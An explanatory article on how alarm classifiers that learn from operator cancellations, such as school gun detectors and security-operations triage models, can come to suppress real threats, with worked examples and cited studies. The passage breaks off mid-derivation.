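# How alarm classifiers that learn from operator cancellations can come to miss real events

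## Alarm classifiers, operators and cancellations

An alarm classifier is a computer system that scores each event and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hospitals use such systems to catch dangerous prescriptions, companies to catch network intruders, and schools to spot guns in security camera footage. The alarm usually goes to an operator, a person (or sometimes a software agent) who decides whether it needs action. A cancellation is the operator's decision that it doesn't. In other fields, the term is dismissal, closure or override.

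Operators cancel many alarms, and each cancellation leaves a record. Many systems use these records to reduce later false alarms by retraining the model, changing the threshold or adding exceptions to a rule. This is usually sensible, but an operator can cancel an alarm triggered by a real threat, and a system can apply a correct cancellation of one event to others that only resemble it. In either case, the next real threat of that kind may not trigger an alarm, which would leave the operator no cue to correct the system's mistake.

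### From event to decision

Omnilert, a company based in Virginia, for example, sells gun detection software that runs on a school's existing cameras. According to Omnilert, the software scans video for shapes, contours and context that fit someone brandishing a firearm. A score measures how good the fit is, and the system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold produces more alarms, a few of them for guns the system would otherwise have missed and many more for harmless objects.

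When a score passes the threshold, the software sends still images and a short video to a human reviewer. In Baltimore County, Maryland, whose public schools introduced Omnilert in 2023, two groups review the alert. In the case described below, Omnilert's own monitoring team saw the image first and forwarded it because it resembled a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. After the company's review, staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel the alert. They notify the county police if they validate it, and nobody is supposed to do anything more if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

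### Recall, precision and base rate

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 events, of which 10 are real threats. The counts here are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No threat | 891 | 9,099 | 9,990 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from real events, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all events that are real, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%.

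The classifier can have 90% recall but 1% precision because harmless events far outnumber real ones. It raises a false alarm on only about 9% of the 9,990 harmless events, but that is 891 false alarms, compared with nine real ones. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth, or 89, would raise precision to only about 9%. An operator who cancelled all 900 original alarms without looking would be right 99% of the time but would dismiss all nine real threats.

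The operator also sees only the "Alarm" column. If the operator's decisions are right, that column is enough to calculate precision. Calculating recall also requires counting the single missed threat in the other column, which nobody checks.

Real figures can be more lopsided than the invented ones. Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, uses walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that officials told the city council the scanners handle 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% trigger an alert. That is roughly 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year, and one BB gun in the part of the following year that officials could report on. The district's chief of staff suggested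 that the scanners work as a deterrent. That may be true, but the scanners would also have found nothing if they had missed weapons, as they have elsewhere. In Utica, New York, in 2022, a student carried a hunting knife through Evolv scanners and later stabbed a classmate, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether 99 false alarms for each real one is too many depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Write *p* for the probability that an event is real, C_false for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

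- raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because it is a mistake only when the event is harmless;
- staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, because it is a mistake only when the event is real.

An alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss. Add *p* × C_false to both sides and divide by the sum of the two costs, and the condition becomes:

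***p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. The rule also shows what judgement a given threshold implies. At a threshold of 1%, C_false is one hundredth of C_false + C_miss, so C_miss is 99 times C_false. Whoever sets that threshold has judged a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even if they never say so. At 0.1%, the ratio is 999.

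Omnilert says the priority of such systems is "not missing a real firearm" and calls eliminating false positives an unrealistic goal. Because missing a gun in a school can lead to deaths, hundreds or thousands of false alarms for each real gun are easy to defend.

The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score of 90% is a probability only if about nine in ten events with that score turn out to be real. C_false also depends on what happens after the alarm. If a trained reviewer looks at a picture and cancels, a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time. If armed officers arrive, the harm is far greater. The same rule therefore gives different thresholds at different stages of the response. Suppose a needless review counts as 1 unit of harm, a needless armed response as 100 and a missed gun as 9,900. The software should then show a reviewer anything with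 at least about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a gun, while the reviewer should call the police only if the chance is above 1 in 100. A very sensitive alarm makes sense as long as a cancellation reliably stops the later stages.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

In Baltimore County one cancellation did not. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools published the timeline:

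- **19:04:** Omnilert's system issued an alert for review.
- **19:05 to 19:06:** Two school safety officials and a county police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **19:17:** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so he called the local precinct.
- **19:23:** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

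Officers pointed guns at the teenagers, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no weapon. The cancellation came before the search, according to the district, Omnilert and the students' complaint, although CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* could be read as placing it afterward.

Findings from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, reported by The Baltimore Banner, explain how the principal came to act on a cancelled alert. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds.

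The students give a different account in the lawsuit they filed in November 2026, alleging that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. No court has yet ruled on that claim. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, reported that the suit was filed in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. Besides damages, the students want a court order barring the district from using Omnilert's product or similar ones until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, the case page of their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

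The inspector general's investigators found that the system had responded to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, and had not identified a chip bag as a threat. They described an unidentified item near the hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at a slight angle. Omnilert had earlier attributed the mistake to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student, Allen, was holding it. Both accounts cite the grip, but they differ on how much the bag mattered.

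Omnilert had sent district staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. This percentage measures how often operators needed to escalate. Omnilert lists real and imitation guns that call for no emergency response, including a police officer's sidearm, a starter pistol at track practice and a ceremonial rifle. An alert for one of these would be a correct detection that needed no police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* therefore goes too far in describing 99% of the alerts as false positives. The software's precision could be higher than the published percentage, which isn't enough to determine how much higher.

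As a rough proxy for precision, though, the number fits the cost rule. If a system's scores were true probabilities, every alarm's probability would be at or above the threshold, and so would the average. An average below 1% would therefore mean that the threshold was below 1% and that a miss was judged more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that the county sees 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each of the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted produces a false alarm about once every two years. That is rare for a single camera, but the people who review the alerts still have to cancel nearly all of them.

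The Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. One score is little evidence of how other alerts are rated. But if similar ratings are common among alerts of which fewer than 1% need police, they are poor estimates of the probability of an emergency.

### What happens to a dismissed alert

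The harm at Kenwood came from people acting on an alarm that the operators had already correctly cancelled. None of the accounts of the case shows that the cancellation later caused the system to miss a gun. The proposed remedies therefore concern how people handle alerts. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many staff receive alerts, having them use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training executives and police twice a year. Responding to the lawsuit in a statement to WMAR-2 News, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

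That is a reasonable rule for dispatching police, but a cancellation can also be used to change the software. Omnilert explains that when a reviewer finds no credible threat, "the alert is dismissed, logged and used to improve the system". The company does not explain there how it does this. It could retrain the model on the dismissed images, raise a threshold or suppress certain alerts from a particular camera. Nor does it explain whether anyone checks a dismissal before the system learns from it, or whether a dismissal in one district changes the alarms in others. The effect on other districts matters because the product runs in more than 600 schools, according to Undark.

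The records that the district has released may contain some of this. In August 2023, Murphy asked Baltimore County Public Schools for the software's code, validation studies and training materials (*Omnilert Information Request*, 2023), and the district eventually supplied a file of records in response. A missing explanation on a company's web page is weak evidence about what the company does.

The records a classifier learns from can be ambiguous. Omnilert's monitoring team passed on the Kenwood image as a likely gun, but the district's reviewers cancelled the alert. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes Omnilert's spokesperson as saying the event was then "marked as resolved in our system". "Resolved" could describe either a bag of chips mistaken for a gun or a real gun that the police had dealt with. Before a model can learn from such a record, someone has to label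 it "real" or "false alarm".

On 22 January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and the school's Omnilert gun-detection system raised no alarm. Omnilert's vice president of marketing told Undark that the gun was not brandished in view of any camera running the detection software. If so, the classifier never had an image of the gun to score, so the case is not evidence that operator cancellations taught it to ignore guns.

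What the system learns from a cancellation like Kenwood's depends on which features of the event it connects with the label, so it matters whether the bag or the hand set off the alarm. Becoming less sensitive to shiny packaging under evening lights will probably do little harm. But if the system becomes less sensitive to a small object held at an angle near the hip, it may miss a student carrying a pistol, who could look similar on camera.

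## How a cancellation changes the system

Omnilert doesn't explain how it uses dismissed alerts, but several companies and research groups in network security have described how they use theirs. They work with security operations centres, where operators (usually called analysts) review alarms about possible intrusions. A cancellation there can change the system in five ways. Engineers can retrain the detector on it, raise the detector's threshold, or write an exclusion, a condition that stops a rule from raising an alarm for matching events. The system can store the cancelled alarm and suppress later ones that resemble it. Engineers can also train a second model, called a triage model, to rank or close the detector's alarms by predicting what operators would decide.

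An invented example shows how much these routes differ in reach. At 2:10 a.m., a company's server, FS-2, uses an account called backup-svc to send 3 GB of files to an outside address that is not on the company's approved list. The alarm classifier scores the event at 0.62, just over its threshold of 0.60. An operator phones the IT department, learns that the company has hired a new backup provider, and correctly cancels the alarm.

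A week later, an intruder takes over backup-svc and copies 3 GB from FS-2 to an unlisted address he controls. The same night, someone runs a password-guessing program on a receptionist's laptop. The original classifier would score this second attack at 0.63. Whether each attack still raises an alarm depends on what the company did with the cancellation.

### Retraining the detector

The system stores the event's features (the properties the detector takes as input) with the label "false alarm". Engineers later retrain the detector with that example included.

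Take a simple detector, a logistic regression with five yes-or-no features: night-time, large upload, unlisted address, account backup-svc and server FS-2. It adds up a weight for every "yes" and converts the total, known as the log-odds, into a score between 0 and 1. One training step on the cancelled alarm lowers all five weights. It changes the log-odds of any other event by:

**−η × *s* × *k***

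Here η is the size of the step, *s* is the score of the cancelled alarm and *k* is the number of "yes" answers that the two events share. With a step of 0.1, the score of the next night's backup falls from 0.62 to about 0.54 and no longer raises an alarm. The theft's score falls just as far, because the theft has the same five "yes" answers. The password attack shares only the night-time answer, so its score falls from 0.63 to about 0.62 and still raises an alarm.

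In a real training run, thousands of other examples also affect the same weights, and a single cancellation usually moves them less than this. But an operator who cancels the backup alarm every night for a month adds thirty such examples.

A cancellation doesn't change the detector until the next training run. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, criticise periodic retraining for this delay, although most of the studies they found on combining operators with models use it. Engineers can't tell from the new weights which cancellation changed them, but they can compare the scores that the old and new versions give to the same events. They can undo a mistake by correcting the label and retraining. Restoring the old version is quicker but discards everything else the detector has learned since.

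### Raising the threshold

If operators cancelled nearly every alarm that scored between 0.60 and 0.65 last month, an administrator might raise the threshold to 0.65. This takes only the scores and the cancellations, and changes one number. The new threshold blocks every alarm that scores below it, regardless of why operators cancelled the earlier ones. The backup no longer raises an alarm, but neither does the theft at 0.62 or the password attack at 0.63, even though the password attack has nothing to do with backups.

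A change to the alarm threshold takes effect at once, and anyone with access to the settings can see it. Restoring the old threshold brings back alarms for future events, but events that scored between the two thresholds while the change was in place will not raise alarms unless somebody rescores the stored logs.

### Writing an exclusion

Many detectors are written rules, such as "raise an alarm for a large upload at night to an unlisted address". After the cancellation, an engineer can add an exception, which covers only the events its wording describes. If it names the server, the account and the provider's address, the backup no longer raises an alarm, but the theft still does because the files go to a different address. If it names only the account, the theft no longer raises an alarm either. An engineer may prefer the shorter exception because it keeps working when the provider changes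 its address. Neither exception affects detection of the password attack.

An exclusion typically takes effect as soon as the engineer saves the rule. Anyone who can read the rule can see the exclusion, and deleting the condition undoes it. Exclusions can accumulate, though, if nobody remembers what they were for.

Software can also draft changes to rules. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system for cloud operations, not security, on a gaming platform where more than ten thousand rules produced about 300,000 alarms a day. The system used alarms that another model had flagged as noise to propose over 300 rule changes, and engineers adopted nearly 100. The adopted changes remove over 50,000 false alarms a day. If the system had applied its proposals automatically, it would have made about 200 changes that the engineers did not adopt.

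### Storing the cancelled alarm

*Reduce False Alerts*, from the software company Splunk, describes how its User Behavior Analytics product uses stored cancellations. Operators cancel an anomaly by tagging it as a false positive. The software converts each anomaly's text, including the user or device, the detection rule and the description, into a vector (a list of numbers), so that similar anomalies get similar vectors. It flags a new anomaly as a false positive if its similarity to a tagged one exceeds a threshold, 0.99 by default, or if it ranks among the most similar. The model runs once a day, at 3:30 a.m., so a tag added at 10 a.m. has no effect until the next day.

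In Splunk's demonstration, a single tag affected many other anomalies despite a similarity threshold of 0.99. An operator tagged a "DNS Protocol Anomaly" on one device, and over the following days the model flagged 37 of the 49 anomalies in the wider category "Suspicious Network Connection". It did not flag those described as "SSH Reverse Shell", a type of connection that can give an outsider control of a machine. Splunk created all 49 anomalies artificially and treats them as false alarms, so the demonstration can't show how many real threats a tag would hide.

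In the backup example, the theft is nearly identical to the cancelled alarm except for the address. Whether it counts as similar enough depends on how strongly the address affects the vector, and an operator can't judge that by reading the alarm.

Splunk keeps flagged anomalies visible so that operators can check them. Correcting a mistaken tag takes more work, because the model learns from tags but not from their removal. An operator who removes one also has to manually find and remove the tags the model added because of it.

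### Training a triage model

Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks, uses a triage model called AACT. The model leaves the detector unchanged and predicts whether an operator would add an alarm to an investigation (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*). If the predicted probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alarm before any operator sees it.

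AACT's most important inputs are operators' earlier decisions. It sorts alarms into about 4,000 categories, mostly by the rule that raised them or by their title, and calculates for each category:

**investigation rate = alarms investigated / alarms resolved**

It does this over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for the customer and across all customers. It also calculates a rate for each account, machine or other entity named in the alarm and uses the highest, so one suspicious entity can keep an alarm's score high. A category with no history gets a rate of zero, the same as a category whose alarms operators always cancel. Other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, can help the model tell these two cases apart.

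Suppose operators had investigated 3 of 19 large-upload alarms at the backup company in the past 30 days, including the only one in the past day. The cancellation lowers the 30-day rate only from 16% to 15%, but it halves the one-day rate from 100% to 50%. AACT refreshes these counts within five minutes, so the cancellation can affect the next large-upload alarm long before anyone retrains the model. If the theft follows soon enough, AACT becomes more likely to close its alarm, because it belongs to the same category and involves the same account and server. The password attack's alarm belongs to another category, so its chance of being closed hardly changes.

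The cancellation also affects large-upload alarms at other customers through the shared rate. That effect should be small, because Turcotte and colleagues found that a customer's own history influences the predictions more.

Operators can see each alarm's score and the inputs that contributed most to it. A mistaken cancellation drops out of the counts after 30 days even if nobody notices it, but it can stay in the training data until someone corrects the label. Some newer systems, including *REFINE* (2026), instead record operators' practice as written instructions for a language-model agent.

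| Route | What the system records | What changes | Reach in the backup example | When it acts | Who can see it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Features, with the label "false alarm" | The detector's weights | Backup and theft; password attack slightly | After the next training run | Engineers who compare versions | Correct the label and retrain, or restore the old version |
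| Threshold | Scores and cancellations | One number | Everything from 0.60 to 0.65, including both attacks | At once | Anyone with access to the settings | Restore the old number |
| Exclusion | A condition describing the harmless event | One rule | Backup; also the theft if the wording is broad | When the engineer saves the rule | Anyone who can read the rule | Delete the condition |
| Stored alarm | The whole alarm and its tag | The list of known false alarms | Backup; also the theft if similar enough | At the next comparison (nightly at Splunk) | Operators, if flagged alarms stay visible | Remove the tag and any tags that the model copied from it |
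| Triage model | The decision, by category and entity | Counts, and later the model's weights | Backup and theft; similar alarms elsewhere slightly | Within five minutes in AACT | Operators who read the explanation of the score | Correct the label; AACT's counts also expire after 30 days |

Retraining, thresholds and exclusions normally act on the detector, so a silenced event never becomes an alarm. Splunk's similarity model and AACT act on existing alarms, which someone can still review. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between tuning a detector and filtering its output.

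### Workload and miss rates

AACT processed about 3.1 million alarms at Sophos over six months and closed 61% of them. Its miss rate, the share of alarms worth investigating that it closed, was 1.36%. Sophos estimated this rate by sending operators a sample, drawn from across alarm categories, of the alarms AACT would have closed.

AACT wrongly closed less than one alarm per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same security event also produced other alarms that AACT predicted correctly. Turcotte and colleagues trace both exceptions to operators mislabelling alarms, so mistaken labels did, in rare cases, lead the system to miss real security events.

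The 1.36% miss rate depends on operators' judgement. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish an alarm's true label from the label an operator assigns, and AACT's live test used the operators' labels. If AACT closes a real intrusion that an operator would also have cancelled, that counts as a correct decision. Suppose operators recognise 90 of every 100 real intrusions and would cancel the other ten. A model that closes those ten and 1.36% of the 90, or about one more, has a true miss rate of about 11%. Operators working alone would also have missed the ten, so the published figure is a reasonable estimate of the misses that AACT adds, but not of the total.

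Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on a public dataset of about 2.7 million alarms from eight simulated networks, with independent labels that link alarms to known attacks. AACT removed 95% of the alarms and missed 9.03% of the malicious ones. The simulation gave AACT the true labels as if operators had supplied them, so none of the misses came from mistaken cancellations. The difference between 9.03% and 1.36% doesn't measure operator error, because the data and the operating conditions differed.

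Earlier work at Sophos offers less evidence. In 2021 Sophos AI described a model with more than 200 features, trained on labels from operators' investigations. In a simulation on past incidents, it removed 39.7% of the false-positive incidents, but Sophos AI gave no miss rate and had not yet integrated the model into operators' work. Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues (2023) reported in *That Escalated Quickly* that a later framework suppressed 54% of false positives with a 95.1% detection rate, so it missed 4.9%. Turcotte and colleagues say that this framework also trained on operators' actions, so its misses are probably disagreements with operators too.

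### Learning when to ask

A triage model can also learn when to refer an alarm to an operator, an approach called learning to defer. In the system that Jalalvand and colleagues built, a priority model rates each alarm from normal (no threat) to critical, and a deferral model either accepts the rating or refers the alarm to the operator. The deferral model loses 5 points if the operator agrees with the rating. If the operator changes the rating, the deferral model gains between 1 point (for an alarm that is really normal) and 9 points (for one that is really critical).

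Write *p* for the probability that the rating is wrong and *R* for the points gained by a correction. Counting only the immediate reward, asking pays when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5, or:

***p* > 5 / (5 + *R*)**

The deferral model should therefore ask about a possibly critical alarm when the chance of a wrong rating is above 36%, but about a probably harmless one only when that chance is above 83%. It gets zero points whenever it doesn't ask, even if it has let a critical threat through as "normal".

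Jalalvand and colleagues used two public datasets to simulate twelve weeks of work by one operator, with about 400 alarms an hour. On UNSW-NB15, the number of alarms sent to the operator fell by 37% over the period, from about 16 an hour to 10. On CICIDS2017, it stayed at about 13.

On UNSW-NB15, the full system gave 197 critical alarms the wrong priority, compared with 1,344 for the priority model alone, and most of the 197 still received a "high" rating. On CICIDS2017, the comparison covers only about 10% of the alarms, because the operator's time ran out. Within that 10%, the full system labelled 3 real threats as normal, compared with 3,007 for the priority model alone. The other 90% kept their original ratings from the priority model, which rated only 62% of critical alarms correctly.

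These miss counts use the datasets' true labels, so they don't depend on any operator's opinion. But the experiment also used those labels in place of an operator's answers, so it included no mistaken cancellations. Mistaken cancellations would matter in practice because the system stores each of the operator's answers and applies it to later alarms with matching features, overriding the priority model. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot revise a wrong answer once it is stored.

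### Why fewer alarms can mean fewer misses

Operators who are instead shown every alarm also miss threats. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tens of thousands of alarms a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large security operations centre where about one in 10,000 daily alarms was linked to a true attack. Operators spend more than half their time reviewing false alarms, according to *Carbon Filter* (2024).

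Under this pressure, operators find their own ways to reduce the load. Ndichu and colleagues describe them writing blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. A company that refuses to learn from cancellations may therefore get cruder filtering that nobody measures. *CORTEX* (2025) illustrates the danger with the breach of the US retailer Target, where security products had raised alarms, but in an environment full of noise.

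A shorter queue can help a lot when operators don't have time to examine every alarm. An operator who examines 39 of every 100 alarms, picked at random, will see 39% of the real threats. If a triage model closes 61 of the 100 and has a true miss rate of 1.36%, the operator can examine the other 39 and will see 98.6% of the real threats. Real operators don't pick at random, so the actual gain would be smaller.

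Even when operators do get through the whole queue, they may recognise more threats in a shorter one. Let *h*₁ be the share of real threats that operators recognise in the full queue, *h*₂ the share they recognise in the shortened one and *m* the triage model's miss rate. The model reduces total misses if:

***h*₂ > *h*₁ / (1 − *m*)**

If operators recognise 80% of threats in the full queue, a model that misses 1.36% of threats increases the total caught only if operators recognise more than 81.1% of those in the shorter queue. At a miss rate of 9.03%, they would need to recognise more than 87.9%. Sophos's experts accepted the 1.36% miss rate partly because operators mislabel more alarms as the queue grows. Sophos AI adds that filtering the detector's alarms lets the company make the detector more sensitive, because operators don't have to handle every extra false alarm.

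The evidence that operators improve is indirect. Turcotte and colleagues report that operators notify customers noticeably faster with AACT, and Gelman and colleagues found that response times for incidents that needed action fell by 22.9%. Faster responses limit the damage from an attack, but these figures don't measure how many more attacks operators recognise.

Which threats the model misses also matters. If 10,000 alarms deserve investigation, a miss rate of 1.36% means 136 wrongly closed alarms. If these are spread across many kinds of attack, operators will still see most alarms of each kind. But the 136 could also be every alarm from one kind of attack, which operators would then never see. Sampling closed alarms by category, as Sophos does, can show which has happened if the categories are narrow enough.

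## What a cancellation says about the event

Sophos counts a closure by AACT as correct if an operator would have cancelled the same alarm. That standard depends on how often operators are right, and the label in the training data may misrepresent even a sound decision. In the backup example, the operator cancelled the alarm after phoning the IT department and hearing about a new provider, but the same click could have had several other causes.

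| Why the operator cancels | What happened on FS-2 | What a model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| No such activity | A faulty log recorded 3 MB as 3 GB | Log entries like this cause false alarms |
| Authorised activity | The new backup provider received the files | This account may send files to this provider while the contract lasts |
| Already handled | An intruder took the files, and a colleague has since locked the account | Events like this are real |
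| Too little evidence | Nobody in IT answers, and the server's logs are gone | Nothing |
| Haste or habit | The operator has cancelled thirty of these alarms and doesn't open this one | Nothing |

Suppose the system stores all of these as "false alarm". The label is correct for the faulty log and the authorised backup, but for the backup it omits the contract, which is the only thing that distinguishes it from a theft. The label is wrong for the theft that a colleague has already dealt with, and nobody knows whether it is right for the last two.

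### Alarms that are correct but need no action

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The researchers asked analysts what they meant by "false positives" and found two meanings. One was a false alarm, raised when there is no security event. The other was a benign trigger, raised when the detector finds what it was built to find but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it.

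One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off a false alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips commands such as "drop table" into a database. The same interviewee also got a flood of correct alarms about outdated versions of Java, which many companies run. Cancelling one of these alarms means that the company has accepted the risk. If a model shared between customers learns from such cancellations to treat old Java as harmless, it may stop warning a company that has never considered the risk.

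The problem is similar in other fields. If an operator cancels a gun detector's alarm because the gun is a police officer's sidearm, the detector may learn to ignore pistols worn at the hip. A doctor may override a warning about an interaction between two drugs because the patient has taken both for years and has regular blood tests. The interaction is still dangerous for a patient who doesn't have the tests.

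Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers. They base this on what interviewees said, not on a count, and they recruited mainly through their own contacts, mostly in Britain and in the security industry. Their survey also suggests that 99% isn't typical of everyone. One respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found one in 50 of every 200.

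Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, did count. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering December 2020 to July 2022:

| Category | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
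| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The benign triggers include 2.7 million alerts set off by outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. They also include 2.7 million notices unrelated to attacks, mostly about logging failures, so the category is broader than the one the interviewees described. But the researchers counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence, so some of the unknown alerts are probably benign triggers too.

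Much of the evidence was outside the alert data. The most active "attacker" in the records, with attempts on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's staff had set up to test its blocking system and never documented. An operator who knows about the scanner can correctly cancel its alarms, but the detector's data show only a machine probing the network. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) points out that an exclusion written for legitimate activity stays in force by default after permission for that activity ends.

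### Failed attacks and undecided alarms

The 27% of alerts that came from failed attacks were mostly scans, in which someone probes many machines for a weak point. The centre's software blocked these automatically, so operators had nothing left to do. If an engineer built a training set by labelling successful attacks "real" and everything else "false alarm", more than a quarter of the "false alarm" labels would describe hostile activity, with about 3,500 of these for every alert labelled "real".

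One of the successful attacks shows what evidence such labels could discard. In November 2021 an intruder broke into a server through a database account that had no password. About a month earlier, the same address had scanned the centre on five different days, including the server it later compromised, and the scans had raised five alerts. Most such scans lead to nothing, and nobody could have acted on every one. But a model that has learned to treat scans as harmless can't use them as supporting evidence when something else looks odd.

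Yang and colleagues warn that labelling them "real" may train a model to raise even more alerts that nobody needs to act on. They recommend that datasets separate successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers.

The unknown alerts are even harder to interpret. They could be undocumented benign triggers, failed attacks, or successful attacks that the centre missed. Ndichu and colleagues' formal description of alert screening allows an alert to have no operator label. If a system offers only "confirm" and "cancel", an operator who wants to clear the queue has to cancel these alerts, and the system then records a lack of evidence as evidence that the event was harmless.

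An analyst who cancels an alarm in haste leaves the same record. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick cancellations. But interviewees at companies that monitor other firms' networks said that analysts pass too many alarms on because they are afraid of missing something, so some of the alarms that operators confirm are not real either.

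Systems can still learn from operators. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend feeding analysts' judgements back into the model, but want it to learn different things from different judgements. From a benign trigger, the model should learn that its prediction was true but unsuitable for this organisation. A cancellation alone doesn't contain enough information for the model to learn this.

### How often operators cancel real events

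The mistaken-cancellation rate is the share of alarms raised by real events that operators cancel:

**P(cancelled | real) = real events cancelled / real events that raised an alarm**

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms, 10 of them for real events. The operators cancel every false alarm and, by mistake, two of the real ones.

| | Cancelled | Confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 2 | 8 | 10 |
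| False alarm | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Total | 992 | 8 | 1,000 |

The mistaken-cancellation rate is 2 out of 10, so a fifth of the real events are mislabeled, and these contradict the eight correct examples the model learns from. An engineer might still think the labels clean enough to train on, because 990 of the 992 cancellations, or 99.8%, are right.

How often alarms are real depends on what counts as a real event. If an operator cancels an alarm because a colleague has already stopped the intruder, clearing it from the queue is right, but the cancellation is still a wrong training label because the intrusion was real. Counting failed attacks makes an even bigger difference. In the Illinois data, real events make up 0.01% of alerts if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed ones do too.

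Measuring the rate requires alarms whose true cause is independently known. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve full-time analysts six cases from their own centre in German-speaking Europe. The researchers had checked each case against the centre's incident records. Using their usual tools, the analysts had half an hour to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

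The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. Two of the cases were real threats, and they accounted for 24 of the decisions. The analysts wrongly dismissed the threat in four of those 24, or about 17%, and left one blank.

That is close to the invented 20%, but two cases are very few, and the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for working operators. A third of the cases were real, while almost no alarms in a normal queue are, and people who don't expect a real event may look less carefully. Working analysts can also ask a colleague or take longer, which should help them.

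In both real cases, security software had stopped the threat before anyone looked. In one, it had blocked a computer's attempt to contact a server that attackers use to control infected machines. In the other, it had quarantined a malicious script. One analyst explained a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK". Moosmann and colleagues don't say which case this referred to, but it fits the "already handled" meaning. Blocking a connection doesn't clean the computer that tried to make it, and whatever infected the computer may try again in a way that the software doesn't block.

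Another case shows how hard it can be to establish the right answer. A machine was making the routine checks that Windows uses to test its internet connection. The study classes this as a false alarm, and nine analysts agreed, but in a footnote the study calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have made such checks. If the footnote is right, the nine were wrong, and the analysts dismissed 13 of 36 real events, or 36%. The traffic is the same either way, so the answer depends on whether this machine was supposed to produce it.

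The analysts were much better at making decisions than at explaining them, and gave a valid explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. In a case about traffic from software developers, eleven of the twelve analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one could say why. Some confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal. So even a correct cancellation may have no usable reason behind it, which limits how much a system could gain by asking operators to choose a reason from a menu.

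### Why the mistakes gather in one place

If operators made mistakes at random, a model could cope with quite a lot of them. Take a group of similar alarms and let *p* be the share that are real. If operators cancel all the false ones and a share *e* of the real ones, the share labelled "real" is:

**(1 − *e*) × *p***

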